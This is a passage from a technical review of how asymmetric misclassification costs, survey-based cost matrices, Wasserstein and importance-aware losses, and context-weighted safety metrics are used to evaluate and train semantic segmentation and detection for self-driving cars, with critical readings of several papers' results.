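This explanation is correct but incomplete. Between human and road, outsiders still have the higher ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost (30 against 10), so using their matrix would result in fewer missed people if road were the only alternative.

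The other class pairs offer a likely answer. The threshold formula for two classes gives the probability above which the rule reports human instead of each of the other groups. These values come from the published matrices:

| Human against | Passengers | Men | Women | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivable (road) | 9% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| Nondrivable (sidewalk, terrain) | 28% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
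| Static (buildings, poles, vegetation) | 26% | 27% | 30% | 28% |
| Info (traffic lights and signs) | 44% | 46% | 33% | 33% |
| Dynamic (vehicles, bicycles) | 50% | 54% | 62% | 70% |

Outsiders and women have the lower thresholds against road, sidewalk and signs, as their stated costs would suggest, but the higher thresholds against vehicles and bicycles. The four groups rank in the same order in the last row as they do by number of overlooked people, from 534 for passengers to 607 for outsiders.

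The outsiders' 70% comes from two cells in their cost matrix. They gave a cost of 10^3.50 to mistaking a vehicle or bicycle for a human, but only 10^3.14 to the reverse, so the false alarm has more than twice the cost of the miss. If a pixel is 60% likely to be human and 40% likely to be bicycle, labelling it human has an expected cost of 0.4 × 3,162 = 1,265, while labelling it bicycle has an expected cost of 0.6 × 1,380 = 828. The outsiders' costs therefore make bicycle the better label, although the default rule would label the pixel human. The passengers gave both mistakes the same cost, so their matrix still gives the label human.

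Changing a threshold near the middle of the probability range also affects recall more than changing one near the bottom. If the network's probabilities are accurate, only about 6 of every 100 pixels with a human probability between 3% and 9% are human, compared with about 60 of every 100 between 50% and 70%. Moving 100 pixels in the higher range from human to vehicle therefore loses about ten times as many human pixels as the outsiders' lower road threshold gains from 100 pixels in the lower range.

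This can explain the reversal only if the network might mistake many of the doubtful human pixels for a vehicle or bicycle. That seems plausible, because riders sit on bicycles, and the person pixels that the network missed in Chan and colleagues' 2019 experiment mostly belonged to partly hidden people. Buildings and poles could also contribute, since the passengers' and men's thresholds are slightly lower for those classes too.

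The explanation comes from arithmetic on pairs of classes and hasn't been checked on the images. A direct test would be to replace those two cells in the outsiders' matrix with the passengers' values and run the rule again. If the number of overlooked people stayed near 607, the explanation would be wrong. The test needs no new survey or training, because the matrices, network and images are all public.

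The two cells are uncertain. The groups' thresholds against vehicles differ because their exponents differ by 0.36. Each group gave roughly 400 answers per column, and if individual answers typically lay two slider positions from the average, chance alone would often produce a gap of about 0.2. Another sample of outsiders might have put the threshold closer to 50% and reversed the order of the groups again. Concluding that stated concern for pedestrians doesn't reliably improve pedestrian detection is therefore safer than concluding that outsiders' or women's values make a car detect fewer people.

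### Would the participants have been satisfied?

The obvious way to judge the result is to check whether using the participants' cost matrix lowered the total cost as they defined it. Chan and colleagues report mean IoU, precision, recall and overlooked people, but not the expected cost per pixel for any group.

The published figures don't establish whether the matrix reduced the overall cost. Under the passengers' costs, each recovered human pixel reduces the total by between about 1,500 and 55,000, depending on what the network had previously labelled it. Each additional false human pixel adds between 1,000 and 5,200 if the network had previously labelled it correctly. The 395,000 recovered pixels would therefore subtract 0.6 to 21.7 billion, and the 624,000 false pixels would add 0.6 to 3.3 billion. The matrix probably reduced the overall cost, but it could have increased it slightly if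 the network had previously confused nearly all the recovered pixels with vehicles.

The cost-based rule is optimal when the network's probabilities are accurate, so a higher total cost would have suggested that the network was badly calibrated. Calculating the total for all five cost matrices would require only the confusion matrices that the test must already have produced.

Comparing missed people with false alarms would also require the same unit for both, but the test counts missed people individually and false alarms only in pixels. The 624,000 additional false pixels could be slightly thicker outlines around real pedestrians, which would hardly affect a car, or could include hundreds of phantom people on an empty road.

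### One network, three cities, single frames

All the results come from one trained network. Training it again from a different random start would change its probabilities slightly, and nobody has measured whether the difference of 16 people between the passengers' and the men's matrices would remain.

The images are also limited. Zhang and colleagues note that the validation set covers only three cities, and Cityscapes' *dataset overview* describes only daytime scenes, in frames selected by hand. Where the borders between people in a crowd are unclear, the annotators labelled the crowd as a single group, which makes a count of individuals less exact.

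The test involved no driving, either on a road or in a simulator. Chan and colleagues say that they examined only the camera's segmentation, and that assessing a complete vehicle with radar and lidar was beyond the scope of their work. Even for the camera alone, a single image doesn't show whether an error persists. Brüggemann and colleagues point out that overlooking a distant person may be harmless if the network detects them in a later frame.

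Cityscapes would allow a partial check, because each labelled image is the 20th frame of a 30-frame video lasting 1.8 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 25 metres in that time, enough to bring a pedestrian from the edge of the larger zone almost to the smaller one. Only the 20th frame has labels, so someone would have to trace each missed person through the other 29, but this would show whether the default rule missed those 211 people throughout the video or only for a fraction of a second.

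## Can the costs be built into training?

The cost-based decision rule changes only how the network's probabilities become labels. Developers can also use the costs during training. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's output is for each pixel. After every batch of images, the training software adjusts the network slightly to reduce the average loss. If the loss is higher for dangerous confusions, the network should learn to avoid them.

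### What cross-entropy leaves out

The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network assigns to the true class y. The loss is zero when p(y) is 100% and grows as p(y) falls. The probabilities of the other classes don't appear in the formula.

Two networks may both assign a probability of 60% to "car" at a pixel that shows a car, but the first assigns most of the remaining probability to "bus" and the second assigns most of it to "road".

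| | Car | Bus | Road | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.51 |
| Second network | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.51 |

Cross-entropy can give two networks' predictions the same loss even when one network is closer to overlooking a car. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use a pair of predictions like this in *Reinforced Wasserstein Training for Severity-Aware Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* to argue that cross-entropy is the wrong loss for a self-driving car.

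An earlier attempt to fix this, *Importance-Aware Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving System* (Chen, Gong and Yang, 2017), weights the loss by class. It sorts the Cityscapes classes into four groups, from least to most important: sky; buildings and vegetation; road, sidewalk and train; and people, most vehicles, traffic lights, signs and poles. Each step up multiplies the cross-entropy by another factor of at least one, so a pixel in the top group gets three factors. The factors grow when the network gives important pixels a low probability for their true class.

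This importance-aware loss penalizes mistakes on cars more than mistakes on sky. But it multiplies both rows of the table above by the same factor, because its weights depend only on the true class. Written as a cost matrix, it would have the same cost in every off-diagonal cell of a given column. Weighting by true class is still common, usually to compensate for rare classes rather than to reflect danger. *RAHF-Net* (2026), a driving network that combines camera and lidar, does it because pedestrians, signs and poles cover so few pixels.

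### The Wasserstein loss

Liu and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest total cost of turning the network's predicted class probabilities into the correct distribution. The cost matrix gives the cost of moving one unit of probability from one class to another.

Finding the cheapest way is normally an expensive calculation, but here it is trivial. The label gives 100% to the true class, so all the earth has to go there and there is only one plan. The loss is therefore

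loss = sum over all classes k of p(k) × C(k, y)

Suppose mistaking a car for a bus costs 1 and mistaking it for road costs 10. The first network's loss is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.3, and the second's is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.1. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss differs between the two networks.

A simpler way to read the formula is as the expected cost of labelling the pixel by drawing a class at random from the network's probabilities. In 100 draws from the first network's probabilities, about 60 would be car, 30 bus and 10 road, for a total cost of 130, or 1.3 per draw. Averaged over the training pixels, the Wasserstein loss is therefore the expected cost per pixel of drawing labels this way.

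No real system picks labels by lottery. Under the most-probable-class rule, both networks would report a car, at no cost. The loss still pushes the probabilities of road and bus to zero, which is useful if it makes the network more robust on new images. But the lottery also has an undesirable effect on the probabilities.

### The network learns to sound certain

Take the pixels from the calibration example again, of which 15% are people and the rest road, with a cost of 10 for a missed person and 1 for a false alarm. If the network gives all of them the same probability p for person, its average Wasserstein loss is

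0.15 × 10 × (1 − p) + 0.85 × 1 × p = 1.5 − 0.65p

This keeps falling as p rises, so the network minimizes it by assigning person a probability of 100%. Cross-entropy is instead lowest when p is 15%, the true frequency.

At these costs, the cost-based rule would also label these pixels as person. In the ideal case, training with the Wasserstein loss builds that rule into the network. But we can then no longer tell from the network's output that 85% of these pixels are road. Temperature scaling can't recover this information, because it would leave the probability of person above 50%.

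Weighted cross-entropy distorts the probabilities less. If 15% of the same pixels are people and people have a weight of 10, the prediction that minimizes the loss is 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.85), or 64%. Anyone who knows the weight can divide it out to recover the 15%.

The Wasserstein loss also barely corrects the network when it is confidently wrong, which matters most for missed pedestrians. Suppose a pixel shows a person and the network gives road a probability of 99.9% and person 0.1%. Cross-entropy pushes up the network's raw score for person with a strength of 0.999 (one minus the probability of person). With the Wasserstein loss, the strength is the probability of person times the current loss, 0.001 × 9.99, or about 0.01. This may be why Liu and colleagues first trained all their networks with cross-entropy and then switched to the Wasserstein loss.

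### The results on Cityscapes

The main results are for older networks such as SegNet, and are best read as history. All figures are IoU in percent.

| SegNet trained with | Person | Truck | Motorcycle | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 62.8 | 38.1 | 35.8 | 57.0 |
| Importance-aware loss | 84.1 | 75.9 | 22.2 | 65.7 |
| Wasserstein loss, all costs equal | 63.0 | 40.1 | 38.2 | 56.3 |
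| Wasserstein loss, costs by true class | 86.4 | 78.5 | 40.2 | 67.4 |

Squaring the costs raised the person score a little further, to 87.5.

These would be enormous gains, but they don't test severity by class pair. For this experiment, Liu and colleagues set the costs by the importance of the true class alone. The Wasserstein loss then reduces to that class's weight times 1 − p(y), which, like cross-entropy, ignores where the remaining probability goes. The version in the table therefore penalizes mistaking a car for a bus as much as mistaking it for road, although the reason for replacing cross-entropy was to distinguish such errors. *Importance-Aware Semantic Segmentation in Self-Driving with Discrete Wasserstein Training* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) had already reported the same scores and left severity-aware segmentation for later.

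Even as a test of class weights, the gains are hard to believe. Chen and colleagues took the cross-entropy scores for Cityscapes from other papers rather than training those networks themselves, so differences in training setup could explain part of the gains. Liu and colleagues repeat those scores in their table. Sky, which gets the lowest importance, improved from 91.8 to 98.2 with the importance-aware loss, and Chen and colleagues could only guess why.

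On CamVid, a smaller street dataset, Chen and colleagues trained one baseline themselves, the network FCN. The importance-aware loss raised its pedestrian score from 64.6 to 69.5 but lowered its score for cars, another top-group class, from 84.5 to 82.2. The gain for people is about five points, compared with 15 for the same network on Cityscapes.

In a more careful follow-up, *Importance-Aware Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chen, Gong and Yang (2018) retrained every network on the same platform, added a version without class weights and this time reported recall for each class. For ENet, a small network, recall for people was 83.0% without weights, 88.5% with ordinary frequency weights, which favour rare classes, and 89.3% with the importance-aware loss. Frequency weights therefore accounted for 5.5 of the 6.3 points gained. The importance-aware loss helped SegNet more,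 raising recall for people 11.4 points above its level with frequency weights. But recall ignores false alarms, so these figures can't show whether the networks also mislabelled more of the scene as people.

The Wasserstein loss has a better control, the row with equal costs. This row suggests that the class weights made the difference and the new formula alone did little for SegNet. Still, an IoU of 86.4 requires both precision and recall to be at least 86.4%. Putting more weight on people usually raises recall and lowers precision, as it did drastically with the altruistic matrix, so it is unclear why both should improve so much here.

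An even stranger FCN score is the person IoU of 91.5 it reached with a variant of the Wasserstein loss. FCN makes its finest predictions at an eighth of the input's resolution and then enlarges them. When Cordts and colleagues reduced the correct labels to that resolution and enlarged them again, they got 88.9. The higher FCN result is possible, because enlarging a network's class scores can give smoother outlines than enlarging finished labels, but it would need to be reproduced before anyone relied on it.

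Liu and colleagues acknowledge that IoU can't show the benefit of severity-aware training, so they show how SegNet classified car pixels. With the Wasserstein loss, it labelled more of them as truck or bus. This is the right kind of evidence, but it covers only one true class, and they never multiply the confusions by their costs to report an expected cost.

### Fewer collisions in a simulator

Liu and colleagues also tested the loss in CARLA, a driving simulator. A second network learned to steer, accelerate and brake by trial and error. It received a reward for driving smoothly and penalties for leaving the lane, leaving the road and crashing, with larger penalties for worse crashes. Its inputs were ENet's internal features for the street scene (the numbers ENet computes before assigning labels) and readings such as speed.

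The table gives the average distance in kilometres between incidents for ENet trained only on cross-entropy and for the same network after further training with the Wasserstein loss.

| | Training conditions | New town | New weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a person | 12.61 → 30.43 | 2.53 → 7.82 | 9.24 → 28.25 |
| Collision with a car | 0.84 → 4.59 | 0.40 → 2.79 | 0.75 → 4.33 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.45 → 1.36 | 0.26 → 1.02 | 0.28 → 1.29 |
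| Leaving the lane | 0.18 → 0.85 | 0.21 → 0.78 | 0.14 → 0.81 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in collisions with people to the greater severity of misclassifying them. But every kind of incident became rarer, and collisions with cars fell by a factor of five to seven, compared with two to three for collisions with people. Lane keeping, which has little to do with recognising pedestrians, also improved about fourfold or more. The car seems to have driven better overall, which could be due to the costs or to the extra training, since the paper doesn't mention a network that got the same extra training with cross-entropy.

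A second test used other researchers' driving system, which works from a label map and a depth camera. The distance between collisions was 12.4 km with cross-entropy, 15.7 km with the importance-aware loss and 20.7 km with the Wasserstein loss. The total distances driven were 31.9, 35.2 and 47.5 km, so each figure rests on two or three collisions, and one more would have changed the order. The reported speeds, distances and completed steps are also inconsistent. By the paper's definitions, the car using the Wasserstein loss should have driven about 2.4 times as far as the one using cross-entropy, but the reported distance is only 1.5 times as long.

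A third test counted how often the car completed its task. In a new town, the success rate rose from 33.7% to 38.3% with the importance-aware loss and to 41.6% with the Wasserstein loss. The importance-aware loss, which weights by true class, therefore achieved more than half of the Wasserstein loss's gain.

### Did the car learn the costs by driving?

Liu and colleagues say that, in the simulator, the final cost matrix was learned together with the driving policy rather than written by hand. This sounds ideal, because if the car crashed after mistaking a person for road, the cost of that confusion would go up, and nobody would need to fill in a survey.

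The procedure is different. It alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the cost matrix fixed and update the driving network, using the rewards from the simulator.
2. Keep the networks fixed and recompute the cost matrix from ENet's features.

For the second step, the software averages the features just before the final layer over all pixels of each class, which gives each class one list of numbers. The new cost of confusing two classes is the sum of the absolute differences between their lists. At first, a hand-set matrix makes up ten elevenths of the result, but its share gradually falls to zero.

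This formula includes neither rewards nor collisions, so a crash can influence the costs only by changing how ENet represents the classes. The paper doesn't show that this happens.

A distance is also the same in both directions. The final matrix therefore gives the same cost to taking a person for road as to taking road for a person, although Liu and colleagues themselves argue that the first is much more severe. (Symmetry at least makes a slip in the paper harmless. The text puts the true class first in the matrix and the loss formula puts the predicted class first, so an asymmetric matrix would have charged a missed person at the price of a false alarm.)

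Worse, feature distance probably measures the wrong thing. Classes that the network separates easily lie far apart, so the highest costs go to confusions it rarely makes. If its features for a pedestrian in a grey coat resemble those for a pole, this method lowers the cost of mistaking the person for a pole.

One could learn costs from driving by deliberately swapping the labels of some objects in the simulator and recording how much worse the crashes get. This would give each direction of a confusion its own cost. The simulator results may still be real, but they don't show that a car can learn how severe its mistakes are.

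### Newer losses

The strongest recent evidence for this kind of loss comes from brain scans. *Label tree semantic losses for rich multi-class medical image segmentation* (Wang, MacCormac and colleagues, 2025) used the same formula as Liu and colleagues, with costs set by distances in a tree of brain regions, and added it to a standard loss that already included cross-entropy. On 42 hand-labelled scans, the average overlap with the correct labels over 108 classes hardly changed, from 79.5% to 79.8%. For the ten smallest classes, however, the share of the surface that the network placed within 3 mm of the correct position rose from 77.0% to 86.4%.

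Wang and colleagues also tried the Wasserstein loss alone in a second task, labelling tissue during brain surgery. Its F1 score was 0.47, against 0.60 for plain cross-entropy. This is consistent with the loss correcting confident mistakes only weakly, though they didn't test that explanation. With the combined loss, raising the penalty for confusions between broad groups improved results up to a point, beyond which they got worse and varied more between runs. This could be a problem for traffic, where people want to penalize some confusions thousands of times as heavily as others.

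The tree makes these costs symmetric too. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (2026), also from medicine, allows asymmetric costs. It multiplies the cross-entropy by a severity that depends on the true class and the class the network currently ranks first, with the highest multiplier for missing a serious condition. The loss still penalizes confident mistakes heavily. But the severity doesn't depend on how the network scores the classes below the top one, so the method can't distinguish the two networks in the car example, which both rank car first.

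For street scenes, the closest recent result is discouraging. *VOLA* (2026) labels simulated driving scenes by vulnerability, on an ordered scale from background to people. Two losses designed for ordered labels, which should penalise mistakes more the further apart they are on the scale, gave a mean IoU of 81.5% and 84.0%. Focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that ignores the order and concentrates on difficult pixels, gave 87.2%, and its average error in ranks was no larger than theirs. The comparison shows that putting severity into the loss doesn't automatically reduce severe mistakes, though it tested an ordered scale rather than a cost matrix.

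Nobody seems to have trained a street-scene network on asymmetric costs that people assigned, such as those from the Wuppertal survey.

### Before or after training?

Applying the costs at decision time is far more convenient than building them into training. Chan and colleagues tried five cost matrices on one finished network; with the costs built in, they would have had to train five. Liu and colleagues report that their loss alone made training on Cityscapes 2.2 times slower than cross-entropy. If a regulator later asked for a different ratio between missed people and false alarms, a developer who had built the costs into training would have to train again, because the network's probabilities would no longer reflect how likely a person was.

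The best direct comparison comes from whole-image classification. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) compared networks trained using a class tree to an ordinary cross-entropy network that used the tree only when choosing its answer. The tree-trained networks had a lower average severity per mistake, but mostly because they made more mild mistakes and about the same number of severe ones. Their probabilities were also badly calibrated, while the ordinary network kept its calibration and nearly all of its accuracy.

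This counts against some methods of training with costs, but it is weaker evidence about street scenes than it seems. Karthik and colleagues prove that with tree costs like theirs, the cost-based rule never rejects a class with a probability above 50%. Most of its benefit therefore came from ranking the second and later guesses, which a label map doesn't use. With asymmetric costs the proof no longer applies, and the rule can choose person at 10% over road at 90%.

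Training could improve the network's probabilities, whereas a decision rule can only work with the ones it gets. If the network gives a half-hidden pedestrian a 0.1% probability of being a person, the rule will report one only if a miss costs about a thousand times as much as a false alarm. At that ratio, it would also report people all over the street. Training could teach the network to recognise that pedestrian, perhaps by using capacity it would otherwise use to tell fences from walls.

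More suitable training images might do the same without confusion costs. Calim, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-oriented sidewalk and road segmentation for smartphone-based assistive navigation*, want to guide blind pedestrians, for whom mistaking road for sidewalk is the dangerous confusion. They measured this confusion separately but trained with an ordinary loss, and found that adding automatically labelled sidewalk photos reduced it fairly consistently. Their results also show that tracking a single confusion can mislead. One training setup cut the rate from 10.2% to 8.7%, but its mean IoU fell from 68% to 55%, so Calim and colleagues didn't count it as safer.

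A fair comparison for street scenes would continue training two copies of the same network for the same time, one with the survey's costs in the loss and one with cross-entropy. The second copy would then use the same costs to choose its labels. If the first copy still had the lower expected cost per pixel on new images, training with the costs would have a benefit that the decision rule can't provide.

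## Is one cost per pair of classes enough to represent harm?

A cost matrix has a single entry for labelling a person as road. The same number applies to a pedestrian two steps from the bumper and to one walking away on the far pavement. It also applies to each wrong pixel separately, whether the wrong pixels form one block or a thin line.

Suppose two networks each label 200 person pixels as road in images 512 pixels wide, taken by a camera with a 60-degree field of view. Network A misses a rim one pixel wide around a pedestrian 10 metres away, which trims the person's outline by about 2 cm. Network B misses a whole pedestrian, 8 pixels wide and 25 tall, who is crossing the street 30 metres ahead. With the Wuppertal passengers' costs, each network's errors total 200 × 55,000, or 11 million. Yet network A still detects its pedestrian, so its car can respond, while network B's car, at 50 km/h,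 would reach the undetected pedestrian in about two seconds. At 10 km/h it would take almost 11 seconds, and the network would have many more frames in which to detect the person.

Safe mIoU has the same problem, because it takes its distances from a label tree and not from the street.

### Blocks and edges

Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, replace the pixel total with a check that returns "safe" or "unsafe" for each image. It has three steps:

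1. Ignore errors outside a critical region. In their test, this region was the bottom centre of the image, with 70% of its height and 60% of its width.
2. Ignore a wrong pixel on the border between two objects if the network gave it the class on the other side of the border.
3. Slide a k × k window over the image and divide the number of remaining wrong pixels in it by k². Report "unsafe" if the result reaches 0.5 anywhere, for any k of 20 or more.

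The second step depends on the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed. If the planner keeps the car half a metre away from everyone, missing 2 cm of a person's outline makes no difference.

Step 3 needs larger windows too because a pattern of errors can pass the small window and fail the large one. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, wrong pixels fill at most a quarter of any 2 × 2 window but four ninths of a 3 × 3 window. Trying every size would be slow, so their algorithm skips sizes that can't fail. If an image has 10,000 wrong pixels, they can't fill half of a window 142 pixels wide, so the search starts at 141. If no window of that size contains more than 1,000 wrong pixels, no window from 45 to 141 pixels wide can fail, so the search jumps to 44.

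The check correctly passes network A, since step 2 removes the entire rim, but it also passes network B. Step 2 removes the outermost pixels of the missed pedestrian, leaving a block of 6 × 23 pixels, which fills at most 30% of a 20 × 20 window. In such a small image, the window is 1.4 metres across at that distance, and a person is too narrow to fill half of it. Cheng and colleagues say that the window size should follow from the camera's geometry, and mention tall windows for thin objects such as pedestrians. A window 5 pixels wide and 20 tall would fit entirely inside the remaining block, and the check would return "unsafe".

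Cheng and colleagues demonstrate the check on two Cityscapes images. It rates the image with 86% of its pixels correct as unsafe and the one with 84% correct as safe. The check can therefore disagree with pixel accuracy, but two images can't show how often this happens or which measure is right when it does. The check also treats all confusions alike, so a large block of car pixels labelled as truck would count as unsafe, just as a missed person would. Cheng and colleagues invite others to add weights for class pairs.

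### A weight for every pixel

Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023), in *What Does Really Count?*, keep IoU but give each wrong pixel a weight:

weighted IoU(s) = correct pixels of class s / (correct pixels of class s + sum of w(i) over the wrong pixels i)

The wrong pixels are those that the network missed or wrongly added for class s. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary IoU. The weight combines five criteria, each between 0 and 2, with 0.5 as the neutral value. With equal emphasis on all five, w(i) is two fifths of their sum. A criterion is high when

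- there are many people in the surrounding part of the image;
- the network is uncertain about the pixel;
- the predicted class is unusual in that part of the image;
- the time to collision is short;
- the confusion has a high cost.

The last criterion is a cost matrix for four groups of classes, based on the injuries that a confusion could cause and the financial cost of such accidents. It gives the highest costs to labelling pedestrians and other vulnerable road users as drivable ground. So a published score already combines class-pair costs with context.

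The time to collision used by Breitenstein and colleagues is a rescaled distance. They assume a constant speed of 50 km/h, derive a critical distance of up to 60 metres from it, and divide the measured depth by that distance. A pedestrian walking towards the road therefore gets the same weight as one walking away at the same distance.

Weighting hardly changed the mean IoU on the full Cityscapes validation set (80.2% before, 80.4% after), but lowered it from 74.1% to 72.3% on a small set of unusual images chosen by hand. Breitenstein and colleagues also relabelled part of a person in one image as road. The mean IoU for that image was then 60.7%, close to the average for a single image, while the weighted version was 56.0%. The lower weighted score seems to reflect this dangerous error, but they don't give the image's weighted score before the change, so some of the gap may have been there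 already.

Adding up the criteria can also give a dangerous error less weight than a milder one. Suppose a lone pedestrian is standing on the road just ahead, and the network labels the whole area as road with near-total confidence. The uncertainty criterion is about zero, and so is the location criterion, because road is expected there. Even with the maximum for collision time and cost and a neutral value for crowding, the weight is only 1.8. A person labelled as a rider, which is a neutral confusion in their matrix, could reach 3.4 if the other four criteria were at their maximum. Breitenstein and colleagues built the score to find unusual images that are difficult for a network, and uncertainty is a sensible criterion for that. As a measure of harm, however, it gives the least weight to confident errors, even though a car is least likely to slow down for a pedestrian it has confidently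 overlooked.

### Counting people by distance

A simpler way to include context is to count people and sort them by distance. Brüggemann and colleagues did this with 50 computer-generated street images, using their braking zones for a car at up to 50 km/h. Each zone includes the smaller ones.

| Zone | Pedestrians | Missed completely | IoU of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 893 | 244 (27%) | 659 (74%) |
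| Up to 50 m | 305 | 15 (5%) | 125 (41%) |
| Up to 25 m | 95 | 1 (1%) | 12 (13%) |
| Up to 12.5 m | 32 | 1 (3%) | 3 (9%) |

Over the whole image, the network misses more than a quarter of all pedestrians. Almost all of the missed pedestrians are outside the largest zone, and some pedestrians in the images are more than 100 metres away. Only one missed pedestrian is within 25 metres. In a plain count, this is one miss out of 244, but the person is within 12.5 metres, where, according to Brüggemann and colleagues, emergency braking no longer prevents a collision and the car has to steer around them.

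The cut-off is crude, since a pedestrian at 49 metres counts fully and one at 51 metres doesn't count at all. Brüggemann and colleagues list the weather, the road surface, the car's path and the pedestrian's movement as further factors, but use only speed.

### Severity from motion

More recent work calculates severity from how things move. The two examples here evaluate object detection, not segmentation. A detector outputs boxes with positions and often speeds, and a label map contains none of these. Anyone applying these methods to segmentation would first have to add depth and track objects from frame to frame.

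*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* asks how hard the car would have to brake for an object that it missed. For an object at constant speed, the required deceleration is

a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

where v is the speed at which the car is closing in, R is the distance and t is a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. For a missed pedestrian standing in the car's path, this gives the following values in m/s², with the paper's severity levels:

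| Distance | Car at 30 km/h | Car at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 0.6 (safe) | 1.7 (safe) |
| 30 m | 1.3 (safe) | 3.7 (moderate) |
| 15 m | 2.8 (moderate) | 8.9 (imminent) |

All six cases are the same confusion and would have the same entry in a cost matrix. The final score is the highest value reached while the detector misses the object, so it rises if the car keeps approaching the undetected object. By this measure, 70% to 84% of missed objects counted as safe.

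For phantom objects, the paper multiplies the average braking demand by how long the phantom lasts to get the speed the car loses unnecessarily. This can reverse a ranking based on the number of phantoms. On nuScenes, one detector produced fewer phantom cars than another (36,239 against 40,172), but they lasted longer and caused a greater total loss of speed (60,242 m/s against 39,955). On a second dataset, the order was reversed. A score based on single images can't include persistence, with or without severity weights.

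The paper recommends these measures for finding failures worth a closer look, not for certifying a car. One measure is in metres per second squared and the other in metres per second, which leaves open how to weigh one against the other.

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, go further and include injuries. Each object gets a weight equal to its criticality times its severity. Criticality is close to 1 if a collision is one second away and close to 0 at four seconds. Pedestrians within about 5 or 6 metres always get the full value because they can change direction abruptly. Severity comes from statistical models of real accidents. For pedestrians, the probability of death is

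P = 1 / (1 + e^(8.0941 − 0.0012 V² − 0.0525 A))

where V is the car's speed in km/h and A is the pedestrian's age. At 30 km/h, this gives 0.4% for a 30-year-old and 5.7% for an 80-year-old. At 50 km/h, it gives 2.9% and 29%. Speed and age alone therefore change the risk of death by a factor of 67 within one cell of the cost matrix. Passengers and outsiders in the Wuppertal survey differed by a factor of six on that cell.

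The object score multiplies the worst error by 16 and the second worst by 4, so that many good detections can't offset a fatal error. (The paper sorts the weights in increasing order, which would put the 16 on the least dangerous object, but this is presumably a slip.) EPSM then combines the object score with a lane detection score, giving more weight to the worse one. With an object score of 0.04 and perfect lanes, the combined score is 0.16, compared with 0.52 for an ordinary average. The last step adjusts for how the two tasks interact. A missed car in the next lane matters less if the system has correctly detected the edge of its own lane, and more if it has mistaken the next lane for its own.

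In Gamerdinger and colleagues' main example, a simulated car fails to detect a vehicle approaching from the left until the two collide. Over 28 frames, the object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the system detects most other objects. The formula works as intended here, but the example can't establish how well the score predicts accidents in general, because the researchers used simulated detectors and only scenarios that end in a collision. They also note that safety and ordinary performance agree in most scenarios.

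Context can change which detector looks best. In *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023) weighted objects by their distance from the car, how close they would come to it, and how soon. In several settings, their ranking of nine nuScenes detectors differed from the official one. Whether the rankings differ therefore depends on the settings, which someone has to choose.

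### The same confusion for a different user

Harm also depends on who is using the label map. Labelling sidewalk as road is the more dangerous mistake when a car uses the map, but labelling road as sidewalk is more dangerous when a blind pedestrian does.

Calim and colleagues therefore used the share of road pixels mislabelled as sidewalk as their main safety measure. They used 2,752 annotated images taken from chest height, and the first author, who is blind, helped choose the classes and interpret the errors.

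| Model | Mean IoU | Road labelled as sidewalk |
|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, trained for accuracy | 71.5% | 9.7% |
| UPerNet, balanced | 71.4% | 8.4% |
| SegFormer | 69.9% | 9.9% |
| DeepLabV3+ | 69.0% | 7.9% |

The model with the highest mean IoU doesn't make the fewest dangerous errors. But the balanced version closes most of the gap in dangerous errors and loses only 0.1 points of mean IoU, far less than the variation between training runs. The two UPerNet models differ only in the order of the last two training stages, so this improvement required almost nothing extra.

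This choice needed only one cell of the confusion matrix and no costs. But the rate in that cell has the same weakness as a cost matrix. It adds together thin errors along the kerb and large areas of road labelled as sidewalk, and Calim and colleagues' example images include both. They call the rate a proxy and say that only tests with blind users can show whether lowering it makes anyone safer.

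### What can be said for class-pair costs

The survey's 30 costs fit on a page. Anyone can apply them to a published confusion matrix, and someone who disagrees can dispute a particular cost. Context weights are harder to check and argue about because they need depth or speed data and a lot of code.

Accounting for factors such as distance doesn't remove human judgment either. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026), a protocol for ranking driving images by risk, uses hand-set weights of 0.23 for pedestrians hidden by vehicles, 0.19 for night and 0.15 for small or distant pedestrians. It treats distance as raising the risk because detectors often miss distant people, whereas Brüggemann and colleagues' zones give distant people lower priority because the car has time to stop. Both choices make sense for their purposes, but a developer could probably justify whichever one produced a better score.

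The two kinds of weight can also work together. Multiply the cost of each wrong pixel by a context weight w(i):

context-weighted cost per pixel = (sum of w(i) × C(k, y) over the wrong pixels) / (number of pixels)

Here k and y are the predicted and true class of pixel i. With a weight of 0 for network A's rim and 1 for network B's missed pedestrian, the totals are 0 and 11 million. Multiplying seems better than adding, as Breitenstein and colleagues do, because a confusion then counts for much only if it is both serious in itself and in a dangerous place. One could also divide w(i) by the size of the object, much as Cityscapes does in its instance-level IoU, to keep large objects from dominating.

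Grouping the misclassified pixels by class pair turns the sum into the total of C(k, y) × N(k, y) × W(k, y) over all pairs, where W(k, y) is the average context weight of that confusion. If two models have the same W in every cell, W can become part of the cost matrix, and ordinary class-pair costs rank the models correctly. These costs can misrank the models when one makes a confusion in more dangerous places than the other, as network B does. Publishing W for the few highest-cost cells would show whether this happens in a given comparison.

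The costs would need a fixed reference situation, such as a person 20 metres ahead in the car's lane. Participants in the Wuppertal survey saw each object in a real scene and may already have considered its distance, so multiplying their answers by a distance weight could count distance twice.

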